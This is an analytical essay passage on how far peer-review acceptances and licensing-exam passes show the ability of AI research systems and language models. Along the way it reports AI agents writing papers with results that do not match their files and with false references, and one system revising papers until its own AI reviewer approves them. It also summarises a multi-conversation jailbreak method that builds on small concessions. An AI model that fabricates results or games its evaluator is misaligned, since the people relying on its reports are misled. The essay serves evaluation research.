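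The computer scientist Cyril Labbé later found more than 120 SCIgen papers in over 30 conference proceedings from 2008 to 2013, according to Scientific American's *Publishers Withdraw More than 120 Gibberish Science and Engineering Papers*. Springer had published sixteen of them and confirmed that the conferences had used peer review. *Decontamination of the scientific literature* (2022) describes a later search by Labbé and Guillaume Cabanac that found 262 papers from SCIgen and similar programs, 197 of which the publishers had not retracted. These counts show that some venues accept nonsense, but they don't give an acceptance rate, because nobody knows how many such papers people submitted.

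In 2013 John Bohannon, a reporter for *Science*, submitted a flawed paper to hundreds of journals and counted the rejections as well as the acceptances. He wrote a template for a dull but credible paper, in which a molecule from some lichen inhibits the growth of some cancer cell, and built in errors that any competent reviewer should catch. A program filled in the names to make hundreds of versions with the same scientific content. Retraction Watch's *Science reporter spoofs hundreds of open access journals with fake papers* (2013) gives the results for 304 open-access journals that charge authors. By the time *Science* went to press, 157 had accepted the paper, 98 had rejected it, 29 appeared to be defunct and 20 were still considering it. Of the journals that reached a decision, 62 per cent accepted the paper.

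Luck played a part even in the correct rejections. infoDOCKET's *Hoax Reveals ‘Wild West’ of Open-Access Science Journals* (2013) reports that only 36 journals sent comments that identified the paper's flaws, and 16 of those accepted it anyway, so at most 20 of the 98 rejections came with such comments.

Bohannon did not test subscription journals, so his result cannot show that open-access journals are worse. He also drew many of his targets from a librarian's list of suspected predatory publishers, which charge fees and provide little or no review. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Open Access Sting Reveals Deception, Missed Opportunities* (2013) gives acceptance rates of 82 per cent for publishers on that list and 45 per cent for journals in a mainstream directory. According to a comment under the article, only 3 of the 157 journals that accepted the paper were in Web of Science, a selective index,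 compared with 36 of the 98 that rejected it. The false-acceptance rate was therefore 8 per cent for indexed journals and 71 per cent for the others. A forecaster who does not specify the venue is in effect choosing the higher rate, since a developer seeking acceptance can submit wherever it is easiest to get.

### The chance of at least one pass

Error rates matter more when a system can try again. Let $p$ be the chance that one entry passes. The chance that it fails is $1-p$. If the tries are independent, the chance that all $n$ of them fail is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one pass is

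$$P(\text{at least one pass}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If each of a system's papers has a 5 per cent chance of acceptance, far below the usual rate at a main conference, the chance that at least one of 20 papers gets in is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64 per cent. With 14 papers, the chance is just over 50 per cent.

| Chance per try | 3 tries | 10 tries | 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 64% |
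| 17% | 43% | 84% | 98% |

Some venues now limit the number of submissions. From October 2026, ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for the main language-processing conferences, caps each author at 20 papers, with at most 5 as first author, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026). If each paper has a 5 per cent chance of acceptance, 20 submissions still give the 64 per cent chance of at least one acceptance mentioned above, and 5 give a 23 per cent chance. A company could presumably spread its submissions across several employees.

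The formula assumes that the papers' outcomes are independent, but papers from one system tend to share faults, so if referees dislike the first they will probably dislike the rest. Suppose the 5 per cent is an average over two equally likely cases, one in which referees never accept the system's papers and one in which they accept 10 per cent. Twenty papers then give a 44 per cent chance of at least one acceptance, instead of 64 per cent. The formula therefore tends to overstate the chance of success from repeated attempts, though 44 per cent is still high for a system that may be poor.

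### How far a pass should move a forecast

The likelihood ratio from the first section is the chance that a system meeting the standard passes (one minus the false-rejection rate) divided by the false-acceptance rate.

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, the journal paper on the AI Scientist, give both rates for human reviewers, as a yardstick for an automated reviewer they had built. They took the figures from the 2021 experiment. The method treats one committee's decision as the truth and marks the other committee against it. Leaving out the 118 papers that authors withdrew, one committee accepted 206 papers, of which the other rejected 107, for a false-rejection rate of 0.52. It rejected 558, of which the other accepted 96, for a false-acceptance rate of 0.17. For a single try,

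$$LR_1 = \frac{1-0.52}{0.17} = \frac{0.48}{0.17} \approx 2.8$$

Now suppose the developer may try $n$ times and announces only that at least one paper got in. Suppose also, to keep things simple, that either all of the system's papers meet the standard or none do. Each line of the ratio then becomes a chance of at least one pass:

$$LR_n = \frac{1-0.52^n}{1-0.83^n}$$

A forecaster can convert a prior probability into odds, multiply by the ratio, and convert the result back into a probability. A prior of 20 per cent is odds of 0.25. Multiplying by 2.8 gives odds of 0.70, so the updated probability is $0.70/1.70$, or 41 per cent.

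| Tries | Chance of a pass if the papers meet the standard | Chance if they don't | Likelihood ratio | A 20% prior becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 17% | 2.8 | 41% |
| 3 | 86% | 43% | 2.0 | 33% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 84% | 1.2 | 23% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 98% | 1.02 | 20% |

After 20 tries, the announcement of a pass is almost no evidence of ability, because a poor system would also have been able to announce one. If the tries are not independent, ten of them count as fewer than ten independent tries, and the true ratio probably lies between 1.2 and 2.8.

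Acceptance is also weaker evidence when a developer sends the same paper to one venue after another until one accepts it. But if a paper was reviewed only once and had a 20 per cent chance of meeting the standard beforehand, acceptance raises that chance to 41 per cent, however many other papers the developer submitted. The number of papers submitted therefore matters a great deal for judging the system but much less for deciding whether to read the paper.

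These figures are rougher than they look. Counting the 118 withdrawn papers as rejections lowers the false-acceptance rate to 0.14 and raises the ratio for one try to 3.4. A larger problem is that the rates measure agreement with another committee, which itself makes mistakes, and not agreement with the true quality of the paper. If the committees err independently, this makes each of them look worse than it is. Suppose a quarter of submissions really deserve acceptance, and let $a$ and $b$ be the chances that a committee accepts a deserving and an undeserving paper. In 2021, again without the withdrawn papers, a committee accepted 26.2 per cent on average and both accepted 13.0 per cent, so

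$$0.25a+0.75b=0.262 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.25a^2+0.75b^2=0.130$$

The solution is roughly $a=0.69$ and $b=0.12$, which gives a ratio of about 5.7. A pass on a single attempt would then raise a 20 per cent prior to about 59 per cent. But committees also make some of the same mistakes, such as favouring fashionable topics or not checking proofs, and these count as agreement. The true ratio could therefore be higher or lower than 2.8.

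Committees may accept more than 17 per cent of weak AI-written papers. The NeurIPS experiments measured how often they accept weak papers by people, which often look weak. A language model can write a fluent, well-organised paper around a broken experiment, and reviewers who treat good presentation as a sign of care will accept more of these. The experiments do not show what the rate is for AI-written papers.

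### What to ask the developer for

Most of the damage in the last table comes from not knowing how many papers failed. If a developer reports that exactly $k$ of $n$ papers got in, the ratio becomes

$$LR = \left(\frac{0.48}{0.17}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{0.52}{0.83}\right)^{n-k}$$

One acceptance in ten now gives a ratio of 0.04, which cuts a 20 per cent prior to about 1 per cent. The same acceptance had raised the prior to 23 per cent when it was announced without the nine failures. Five acceptances in ten give a ratio of 17. Meeting the milestone above, which requires at least three in ten, gives a ratio of about 4 and raises 20 per cent to 50. But exactly three acceptances give a ratio of 0.85, which slightly lowers the probability, so a forecaster should record the count even when the milestone requires only reaching the threshold.

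Any estimate of how often the system succeeds should count the drafts that the developer never submitted. The formulas above should leave them out, because referees can't misjudge a draft they never see. If a developer submits the best of every ten drafts and half of those are accepted, the system's success rate per draft could be as low as 5 per cent.

Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), who built the AI Scientist-v2, are unusually open about how they selected its workshop papers. The system produced about 40 ideas, and people chose three. It then wrote several complete manuscripts for each idea, and people submitted the best one. The team says it wanted to know whether at least one paper could pass, "not what fraction of the time it can do so". Lu and colleagues add that without this filtering the system would still have produced the same papers, along with others and at greater total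 cost. That is true, but a reader can't work out the success rate without knowing how many others there were, and the team says only that there were "several" manuscripts per idea.

The forecaster also needs the pass rate of human entries at the same venue in the same year, and needs to know whether it counts withdrawn papers. The 2021 duplicates had an acceptance rate of 22.7 per cent with withdrawn papers included and 26.2 per cent without them. The pass rate limits what a single pass can show. At a venue that accepts 70 per cent of entries, even a system certain to pass is only $1/0.7$, or 1.4, times as likely to pass as an average entrant, so one pass can multiply the odds that a system is better than the average entrant, rather than equal to it, by at most 1.4. At a venue that accepts 32 per cent, the limit is 3.1. Sakana's one success in three came at a workshop with a 70 per cent acceptance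 rate, where three average papers would have had a 97 per cent chance of at least one acceptance.

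## Peer review: what AI-written papers have passed

The best-known AI-written paper to pass peer review came from the AI Scientist, at an ICLR workshop in 2025. Later that year, Intology's Zochi got a paper into the main conference of ACL, which is much more selective. People worked alongside both systems, and what an acceptance shows depends on how much they did. The larger studies of 2026 cover hundreds of papers and report the failures too, but they used volunteers, the researchers themselves or other AI systems as judges instead of a conference's own referees.

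### How the AI Scientist works

The AI Scientist is a program that directs several language models through a research project. People supply one version with code that already runs a standard experiment. The other version, which produced the workshop papers, writes its code from scratch. Lu and colleagues describe the process in four phases.

First, the user names an area of machine learning, and the system proposes hypotheses with a plan for testing each one. It searches Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, and discards ideas that are too close to published work.

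The system then runs experiments as a branching search. A language model plans an experiment and writes the code. If the code crashes, the system records the error and marks the attempt as faulty. If it runs, the system graphs the results, and a model that can read images checks the graphs for problems such as missing legends. The system then picks several earlier attempts to develop further, sometimes a faulty one to repair and otherwise the most promising. It repeats this search in four stages: getting a simple prototype working, tuning the settings, carrying out the main study, and removing parts of the method one by one to see which matter. Each stage starts from the best attempt in the previous one.

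In the third phase, a language model fills in a conference template section by section from the notes and graphs, and runs 20 rounds of searches for papers to cite. Finally, an automated reviewer built from language models scores the paper. The scores rose with newer underlying models and with more computing per paper, which Lu and colleagues take as a sign that the system will keep improving. This is weak evidence by itself, because the reviewer accepted about half of the human-written papers that ICLR had rejected.

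### The workshop experiment

The team chose a workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which invites papers on methods that did not work as hoped. This suited a system whose ideas often fail. The ICLR leadership, the workshop's organisers and a university ethics board agreed to the experiment beforehand.

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange et al., 2025) gives the fullest account of what people did. Besides choosing the ideas and manuscripts, as described in the last section, the team influenced which ideas the system generated. After a first batch based on the workshop's theme, they changed the system's instructions to favour practical fields such as finance and agriculture, and one of the three chosen ideas came from that second batch. Nobody edited the code, results or text. The team compares its role to that of a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit.

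The comparison is fair, but a professor's judgement is a real contribution. According to Lu and colleagues, one test for choosing a paper was whether the code ran without errors and correctly carried out the proposed idea. Conference reviewers rarely check this, and the later studies below found that AI-written papers often fail this test. The selection therefore removed many of the papers with errors a referee might not notice.

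The three papers were among 43 submissions. The organisers told reviewers that some submissions might be AI-written, without saying which, and let them decline to review such papers. One of the three scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10. Its average of 6.33 put it in about the top 45 per cent of submissions, at a workshop that accepted 70 per cent. The other two scored too low to be accepted.

The reviewer who gave the 7 was confident in the assessment but wanted a better explanation of why the method should work and a test on a newer type of network. One of the reviewers who gave a 6 reported a confidence of 2 out of 5, which on that form means the reviewer quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper, so that score is weak evidence of quality. The workshop also had no stage for authors to reply to reviewers, so the system never had to defend its work.

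The team withdrew the paper after the reviews, as planned, because it did not want to set a precedent before researchers had agreed on rules for publishing AI-written work. The organisers therefore never wrote a meta-review, and Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) acknowledges that they could in theory still have rejected the paper. The organisers told the team that they would very likely have accepted it, which is plausible given its rank. "Passed peer review" here means that the scores cleared the usual threshold, not that the organisers accepted the paper.

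The paper reports a failed attempt to help neural networks combine familiar pieces in new ways, which they often struggle to do. The system proposed penalising a network whenever its internal representation changed a lot from one step of a sequence to the next. On made-up arithmetic problems, the penalty did not improve performance and sometimes worsened it.

Yamada and colleagues found problems in the paper that the reviews they published do not mention. By examining the code, they found that about 57 per cent of the test data overlapped with the training data, so the tests partly measured memorization. One caption misdescribed its graph, and one figure contradicted a claim in the text. The paper also credited a well-known type of network to a 2016 textbook instead of its inventors.

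The team judged that this paper was good enough for a workshop, but that none of the three was good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32 per cent of submissions that year. I would give that judgement more weight than the reviewers' scores, because the team had reason to be generous to its own system.

In an outside audit in 2025, Joeran Beel, Min-Yen Kan and Moritz Baumgart ran the first AI Scientist. Five of its twelve experiments failed, and four of the seven papers it completed contained wrong numbers. The later version is better at repairing its own code, so these rates do not apply to it. But they give some idea of how much the selection mattered, because they show the kind of output a person choosing papers would have to discard.

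Other developers reported workshop acceptances at about the same time. An ICLR 2025 workshop accepted a full-length paper by Carl, a system from the company Autoscience, according to R&D World. Sakana AI notes that another group had submitted partly AI-written papers to ICLR's track for very short papers. The reviewers recommended rejection on average, but the track, which aims to be inclusive, accepted the papers. Acceptance in such cases is weaker evidence than the reviews, so a forecaster should ask for both.

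### Zochi at the ACL main conference

Intology's *zochi publishes a paper* announces that Zochi is the first AI system to "independently pass peer review" at a top-tier conference. Zochi's paper is about jailbreaking, or getting a language model to break its own safety rules. Its method, Tempest, holds many conversations with the target model at once, tracks and builds on small concessions, and shares what works between conversations. Intology reports that the method succeeded every time against GPT-3.5 and 97 per cent of the time against GPT-4.

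ACL's main conference is much more selective than a workshop. In 2025 it accepted 1,700 of more than 8,300 submissions, about 20 per cent, and another 1,392 went to a companion publication called Findings. By the reasoning in the last section, one acceptance at that rate can multiply the odds that a system is better than the average entrant by up to about five, compared with 1.4 at the AI Scientist's workshop. Intology says the area chair's score put the paper in the top 8.2 per cent of submissions.

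"Independently" is too strong, though. According to the same announcement, people:

- set the general subject, "novel jailbreaking methods";
- made the figures, formatted the citations and corrected small errors in the writing;
- reviewed the paper internally several times and verified all the results and code;
- decided that this paper was worth submitting;
- wrote the replies to the reviewers without using the system.

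The first two items matter little, because a human student also gets a broad subject from a supervisor, and no referee accepts a paper for its citation format. The checking matters more, because it would have caught invented results before a referee saw them. Intology does not report what the checks found, so an outsider can't tell whether the paper needed them. The replies also matter, since reviewers' objections can get a borderline paper rejected, and answering them requires understanding what the experiments do and don't show. The paper would fail the condition on human help in the milestone set out earlier for this reason alone, whatever the logs showed.

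Intology says it submitted only one paper, which would rule out success through repeated attempts at ACL. It does not say how many papers Zochi had written by then. An earlier version of the paper had appeared at an ICLR workshop, so the work had already been through one round of review.

If the account is accurate, the system still found the research direction, designed the method, ran the experiments and wrote nearly all the text of a paper accepted by one of the most selective conferences in its field. The subject probably helped, because a jailbreaking method either gets the forbidden answer or doesn't, so a system can try many variations and measure each one quickly. Testing ideas this way is harder when nobody agrees on how to measure success.

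Claims that an AI-written paper passed peer review usually reach the public through the company that built the system. Before counting a conference or journal acceptance, a forecaster should check the venue's own proceedings, which show whether the paper got in and to which track, but not who did the work.

### A hundred and sixty-six papers, good and bad

When a developer publishes everything a system produces, readers can estimate its success rate. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *FARS* with a system from the company Analemma. They gave it nine research topics, such as continual learning and memory in AI agents, and let it explore beyond them. It ran for 417 hours and produced 166 papers for about $186,000, or $1,120 each. More than half of the papers were on topics outside the original nine. The company released all the papers, including the weak ones, along with the code,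 logs and data.

It then recruited volunteers, most of them PhD students and all with some reviewing experience. They wrote 282 reviews of 140 papers, scoring them on ICLR's scale, where 6 is the threshold for acceptance. The average score was 3.17. Just under 18 per cent of the scores were 6, and none were higher.

Sixteen papers averaged 6, but 14 of them had only one reviewer. The other two were among the 95 papers with two or more reviewers, and every reviewer gave them a 6. Those 95 papers received 237 reviews, about 36 of which gave a 6. If the 6s had been distributed at random, one or two papers would have received only 6s. There is therefore little sign of a small group of papers that experts consistently liked, though a sample this size could easily miss such a group.

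The review was easier than a real conference's in some ways and harder in others. Reviewers chose which papers to review and were told not to mark papers down for being short or for reporting a failed hypothesis. Two of the named reviewers are also among the paper's authors. These conditions probably raised the scores. But reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, could see the code and logs, and had to look for invented results and false citations. They reported such problems in 39 of the 140 papers. An ordinary referee might have missed many of them.

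The system had the most trouble with contribution, which got the lowest average of the three quality marks, while presentation got the highest. Contribution also had the strongest correlation with a paper's overall rating (0.74), and presentation had the weakest (0.45).

### When reviewers can see the code

The human volunteers could see the code. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what a reviewer misses without it by scoring each AI-written paper in different ways. Its set-up, ResearchArena, gives an off-the-shelf coding agent short guidelines and a computer science subject, and leaves the rest to the agent. Three agents each made three attempts at 13 subjects, producing 117 papers at about $9 each.

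The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI system, read only the papers. The three agents then reviewed every paper with access to the code and logs. Finally, the researchers checked the papers against the files by hand.

| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford reviewer's score, paper only | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Agents' score, with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
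| Papers whose results or settings did not match the files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with false references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with too little evidence | 26% | 41% | 82% |

In the first row, Claude Code's papers appeared to match human-written ICLR submissions, which the Stanford reviewer gave an average of 5.42. Scores in the second row are lower for every agent. Part of the drop may come from the change of reviewer, since the Stanford system did not rescore the papers with access to the files. The last three rows don't have that problem, because they come from checking specific numbers, references and experiments.

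Codex was the most honest and most cautious of the three agents. It avoided false claims largely by calling its studies pilots and running few experiments. Giving it much more powerful hardware did not raise its scores.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the 117 papers reached the standard of a top venue. This is one team's judgment, since no outside referee reviewed the papers and the hand checks deliberately did not assess novelty. The rates of false results are more reliable, and they matter for the acceptances above. Developers who submit an agent's papers without checking them will often submit numbers the agent did not obtain, and checking them is part of the research.

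### Judges who had answered the same question

By contrast, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used very few papers and judges who knew the subject as well as anyone. As mentioned earlier, the judges were researchers grading AI agents' attempts at the researchers' own unpublished questions. Kirgis and colleagues argue that blind peer review is a poor test of AI research.

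In the two main runs, an agent built on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra money for computing. One research question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect a change in the kind of data given to a model for tables. The original papers' authors scored the agent's papers 2 (reject) and 1 (strong reject) out of 6. Both broke the page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

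The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of the eleven colleagues who made a prediction beforehand had expected them to get stuck. Their research decisions were poor. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests and used less than half of their budget. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the experiments.

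The judges knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers to the questions, so they may have been harsh. But their complaints were specific, and the agent raised many of the same ones in its own final reviews. A repeat of one experiment with a different model and agent program failed in much the same ways. The larger doubts are about the sample of only two questions and about when the tests were run. The team plans to try stronger models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, and these results give little evidence of what those models can do.

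*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that chose its own research questions and produced five papers without any research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers favourable or borderline for a workshop and below the standard of a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty. Nobody had calibrated those reviewers against human decisions. The more useful finding is that the one or two sentences that set the research area changed the kind of research the agent produced, so people keep some influence over the result even when a milestone lets them name only a broad subject.

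### ScientistTwo and its AI reviewers

The strongest claims of 2026 come from Google. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave their system 107 problems from papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. For each one, the system lists the weaknesses of the published method, proposes improvements and tries them on a small part of the data. It runs the promising ones in full, tests which parts of the best one matter, and writes a paper. An AI reviewer called ScholarPeer scores the draft. If the score is below 8 out of 10, the system runs further experiments to answer the criticisms and revises the paper. Another model makes the final decision.

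The system beat the published method on 86 of the 107 problems. ScholarPeer accepted 79 (92 per cent) of the resulting papers, and the Stanford reviewer accepted 62 (72 per cent). Nam and colleagues describe the system as an expert-level research agent whose papers meet the acceptance threshold of leading conferences.

The first of those acceptance rates is inflated because the system revised each paper until ScholarPeer rated it highly. Nam and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the Stanford reviewer, which was not used in the revisions, as the fairer test. Their comparison of 49 papers after different numbers of review rounds shows the difference between the two reviewers' ratings.

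| Rounds of review and revision | ScholarPeer accepts | Stanford reviewer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 of 49 | 24 of 49 |
| One | 39 of 49 | 36 of 49 |
| Two | 46 of 49 | 34 of 49 |

Both reviewers thought the first round improved the papers, so the system was probably fixing real faults. Only the reviewer whose approval the system was optimizing for thought the second round improved them.

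The Stanford reviewer has weaknesses too. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 200 papers submitted to ICLR and classed its reviews as acceptances for 76 per cent of the papers that the conference had accepted and 52 per cent of those it had rejected. The tool is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely to accept a good paper as a poor one, and its acceptance would raise a 20 per cent chance that a paper is good to 27 per cent. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, it was the most lenient of the AI tools and recommended accepting early drafts of papers whose final versions the experts rejected.

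AI reviewers do not always give high scores. *MLReplicate* (2026) put 37 papers from several research systems through the automated review of a conference for AI scientists, and no system averaged more than 2 out of 4. ScientistTwo's two reviewers also rejected all four papers they read that a conference for AI-generated research had accepted. ScientistTwo's papers are therefore probably better than those of earlier systems, but their high marks from AI reviewers can't show that human referees would accept 72 per cent of them.

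The 72 per cent also leaves out the 21 problems on which the system failed. If those are counted, 58 per cent of its attempts produced a paper that the Stanford reviewer accepted. Every problem came from a paper that human referees had already accepted, so the system was given a worthwhile question, a method to beat, and suitable data and measures of success. Choosing those is much of a researcher's work, and the FARS and persona studies suggest that AI systems are weakest at it.

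The improvements on published methods are better evidence of ability than the review scores, since anyone with the code can check them. The median gain was a modest 7.7 per cent, but a few very large gains pulled the average up to 25.2 per cent. Some of the gain may be luck, because the system tried many ideas on the same data and kept the best, as human researchers often do.

ScientistTwo also suggests that developers can reduce the false reporting that ResearchArena found. Without the system's checking agents, the written method matched the code in 39 of 50 papers, and 19 of 1,840 references were false. With the agents, the method matched the code in all 49 papers, and no references were false. An independent audit would be more convincing, because the system had already corrected its papers using the same kinds of check that the audit applied.

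### Mathematics

In mathematics, a computer can check proofs, the part of refereeing that machine-learning reviewers do least reliably. A proof assistant such as Lean requires the author to write the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results, however long the proof is.

A person still has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Suppose someone wants to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, but writes that infinitely many pairs differ by *at most* two. The computer would accept a trivial proof, because every prime differs from itself by zero. Experts can read the statement closely, though, because it is usually far shorter than the proof. They can also have Lean list the axioms a proof uses, which exposes any assumption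 the author slipped in.

A false theorem has practically no chance of passing the kernel, so a thousand failed attempts don't make a successful one less convincing. The number of failures still matters for judging how reliable or expensive the system is.

Machine learning has no equivalent. Rerunning the code can confirm a reported number, but not that the experiment was a sensible test of the hypothesis.

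Once a computer has settled whether a result is correct, referees still have to judge whether it is important and whether the paper helps anyone understand it. Mathematicians agreed long ago that famous problems such as the Riemann hypothesis are important, so publication would add very little to the proof by Claude and Levent Alpöge, which the Lean community has verified, as Zvi reported in the article cited earlier. When an AI system chooses its own theorem, importance is the main question, because a program can prove endless true statements that nobody has any use for. Expert opinion is then the best evidence available, and it doesn't have to come from a journal. For example, Timothy Gowers, who thought OpenAI's disproof of the Erdős conjecture deserved a place in the *Annals*, is the sort of person the journal would ask.

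It is harder to judge whether a proof adds to understanding than whether it is correct. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners accepted that AI can now solve major problems. They argued that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark, because solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. A forecaster can accept this and still use a solved problem as a milestone for the ability to find proofs, provided the criteria name the problem in advance and require a computer-checked proof. But such a proof can run to many thousands of lines, and mathematicians may learn little from it until someone, human or AI, explains why it works. A milestone for doing a mathematician's whole job therefore needs human judges, who should read the explanation as well as the theorem.

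## Licensing examinations: what a pass leaves untested

Licensing boards rely on much more than a written exam, because a licence is a prediction about the holder's conduct. Most of the other evidence they use has no counterpart for a language model.

### The other requirements for a licence

In most American states, a future lawyer needs a law degree before taking the bar examination. The state also checks the applicant's character for problems such as fraud or false statements on the application form. Doctors work under supervision for years after medical school, and the main accountancy bodies require practical experience that a supervisor has signed off. After admission, clients and patients can sue a professional whose mistakes harm them, and the licensing body can take away the licence.

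Law relies on its exam more than medicine does, because most American states let new lawyers take on clients without a period of supervised practice. The bar exam is therefore a good test of the claim that passing an exam shows professional competence. *The February 2025 Bar Exam* (California State Auditor, 2026) describes California's two-day exam. Candidates answer 200 multiple-choice questions, write five one-hour essays and spend 90 minutes on a "performance test", in which they use a set of source documents to complete a task. The performance test comes closest to a lawyer's daily work, but no part of the exam requires candidates to get the facts out of an evasive client, keep track of a filing deadline for months or turn down a case that is beyond them.

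An AI system that passes a licensing exam has met only one of the requirements for a licence. It has no supervisor's report and no licence to lose. A client could still sue the company that sells the system, which gives the company a reason to be careful but provides no further evidence about the system itself.

### GPT-4 and the bar examination

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10 per cent of test takers. The exam was the Uniform Bar Examination, which many US states use and which is scored out of 400. Daniel Martin Katz, Michael Bommarito and colleagues had given GPT-4 every section of the July 2022 exam, and it scored 297, according to ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*. OpenAI reported 298. Three months earlier, *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*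 (2022) had tested the previous model, GPT-3.5, on the multiple-choice section and predicted that a language model would pass that section in the near future.

Newspapers widely repeated the 90th-percentile figure, but its source is unclear. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that OpenAI's technical report gave no source for it, although the report gave sources for the other exams. The organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles. The closest match Martínez found was a chart from the February 2019 bar exam in Illinois, in which a score of 300 falls at the 90th percentile.

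Most people who take the bar exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 candidates were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. Repeat takers score much lower than first-time takers, so a given score ranks higher in February. Martínez therefore compared GPT-4's score with three other groups.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and performance test |
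|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

He estimated the last two rows, because nobody publishes those distributions. He assumed that first-time scores follow a bell curve with an average of 287.6, and inferred their spread from the pass rate in New York. On that curve, 62 per cent of first-time candidates score below 298, and 31 per cent score below 270, the most common pass mark. To compare GPT-4 with those who passed, he removed the people who failed:

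$$\frac{0.62-0.31}{1-0.31}\approx 0.45$$

The abstract of his article gives the 48th percentile for this group, but his table lists that percentile for a score of 300. The correct percentile for 298 is the 45th, as given in the text.

The right comparison group depends on the question. First-time candidates are a reasonable group for comparing GPT-4 with law graduates. Those who passed are a better group for comparing it with working lawyers, and the essay column matters most there because lawyers spend more time writing than answering multiple-choice questions. On essays, GPT-4 did worse than about 85 per cent of the people who passed.

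Even the essay score may be too high. In a real exam, trained markers follow a detailed guide for each question and first mark 30 practice essays to make sure they agree. Katz and his colleagues are lawyers, but did not report training in marking the exam. They compared GPT-4's essays with "representative good answers" from Maryland, but the scores of those answers are unknown. They also initially knew which essays were GPT-4's. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the original researchers reject Martínez's conclusion.

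The dispute over percentiles casts little doubt on whether GPT-4 passed. It scored 158 out of 200 on the multiple-choice half, a result Martínez reproduced. It then needed only 115 on the written half to reach 273, Arizona's high pass mark, and he estimates that only about 5 per cent of first-time candidates score below 115. The researchers gave it 140, so GPT-4 would have failed only if they had overmarked it by more than 25 points. A forecaster who had asked whether a model would pass the bar by 2023 could therefore have resolved the question Yes with some confidence, but a question about the top 10 per cent would still be in dispute because OpenAI never named the comparison group.

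The instructions given to the model also change its score. When Martínez told GPT-4 only "Please answer the following question", it got 70.9 per cent of the multiple-choice questions right. When he added sample questions with worked answers and a fuller description of the task, it got 79.5 per cent. Among first-time candidates, those scores are at the 64th and 87th percentiles. Anyone setting an exam-based milestone should therefore fix the instructions in advance. Otherwise, a developer can try many versions and report the best score.

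*Caveat Lector* (2024) argues that a single pass is weak evidence of how a model would handle real legal problems, partly because OpenAI disclosed nothing about the training data. Martínez adds that the exam is closed-book for people but effectively open-book for a model that has absorbed so much legal text. Both objections weaken the inference from the score to legal ability, though neither shows that GPT-4 couldn't do legal work. The inference is also undermined by the finding in the first section that systems without professional judgement can pass.

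### Medicine, accounting and finance

Scores on exams in other professions have followed the same course. In 2023, *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE*, by Kung, Cheatham and colleagues, reported that ChatGPT scored at or near the pass mark of about 60 per cent on the American medical licensing exam. By 2026 language models were achieving nearly perfect scores on such exams, according to the Oxford trial described below.

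In *Is it All Hype?* (2024), Eulerich, Sanatizadeh and colleagues tested ChatGPT on the exams for four accounting qualifications, including the one for American public accountants. The GPT-3.5 version averaged 53.1 per cent. Switching to GPT-4 added 16.5 points. Showing the model examples and letting it use tools added another 15.5, bringing the average to 85.1 per cent, enough to pass all four. Almost half of the improvement therefore came from how the researchers set up the test.

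The Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exams have three levels, and the last includes written answers. The CFA charter is a voluntary qualification, not a licence, but employers treat it as a mark of competence. In *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models 980 questions from mock exams. Six models passed all three levels, and the best score on the first level was 97.6 per cent. The exams had become too easy to separate the leading models of 2025, and the models of late 2026 are considerably stronger.

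The arithmetic of a test near its ceiling makes this clear. Suppose one model would get 97 per cent of all possible questions right and another 95 per cent. On separate papers of 200 questions, chance alone gives the difference between their scores a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.97\times0.03}{200}+\frac{0.95\times0.05}{200}}\approx 0.02,$$

or two points, which is as large as the difference itself. Giving both models the same questions reduces the error but does not remove the problem.

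Mistakes in the answer key also limit what the highest scores can show. Twelve days before California's February 2025 bar exam, the State Bar's legal expert found possible legal errors in six of the 200 multiple-choice questions. On such an exam, a candidate who always knew the law might score only 97 per cent, and a higher score would require giving some of the wrong answers in the key. Most exams are better made, but differences of a point or two at the top can't show which model knows more. Exam scores can still show that a small or cheap model has reached a basic standard.

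### The same models with members of the public

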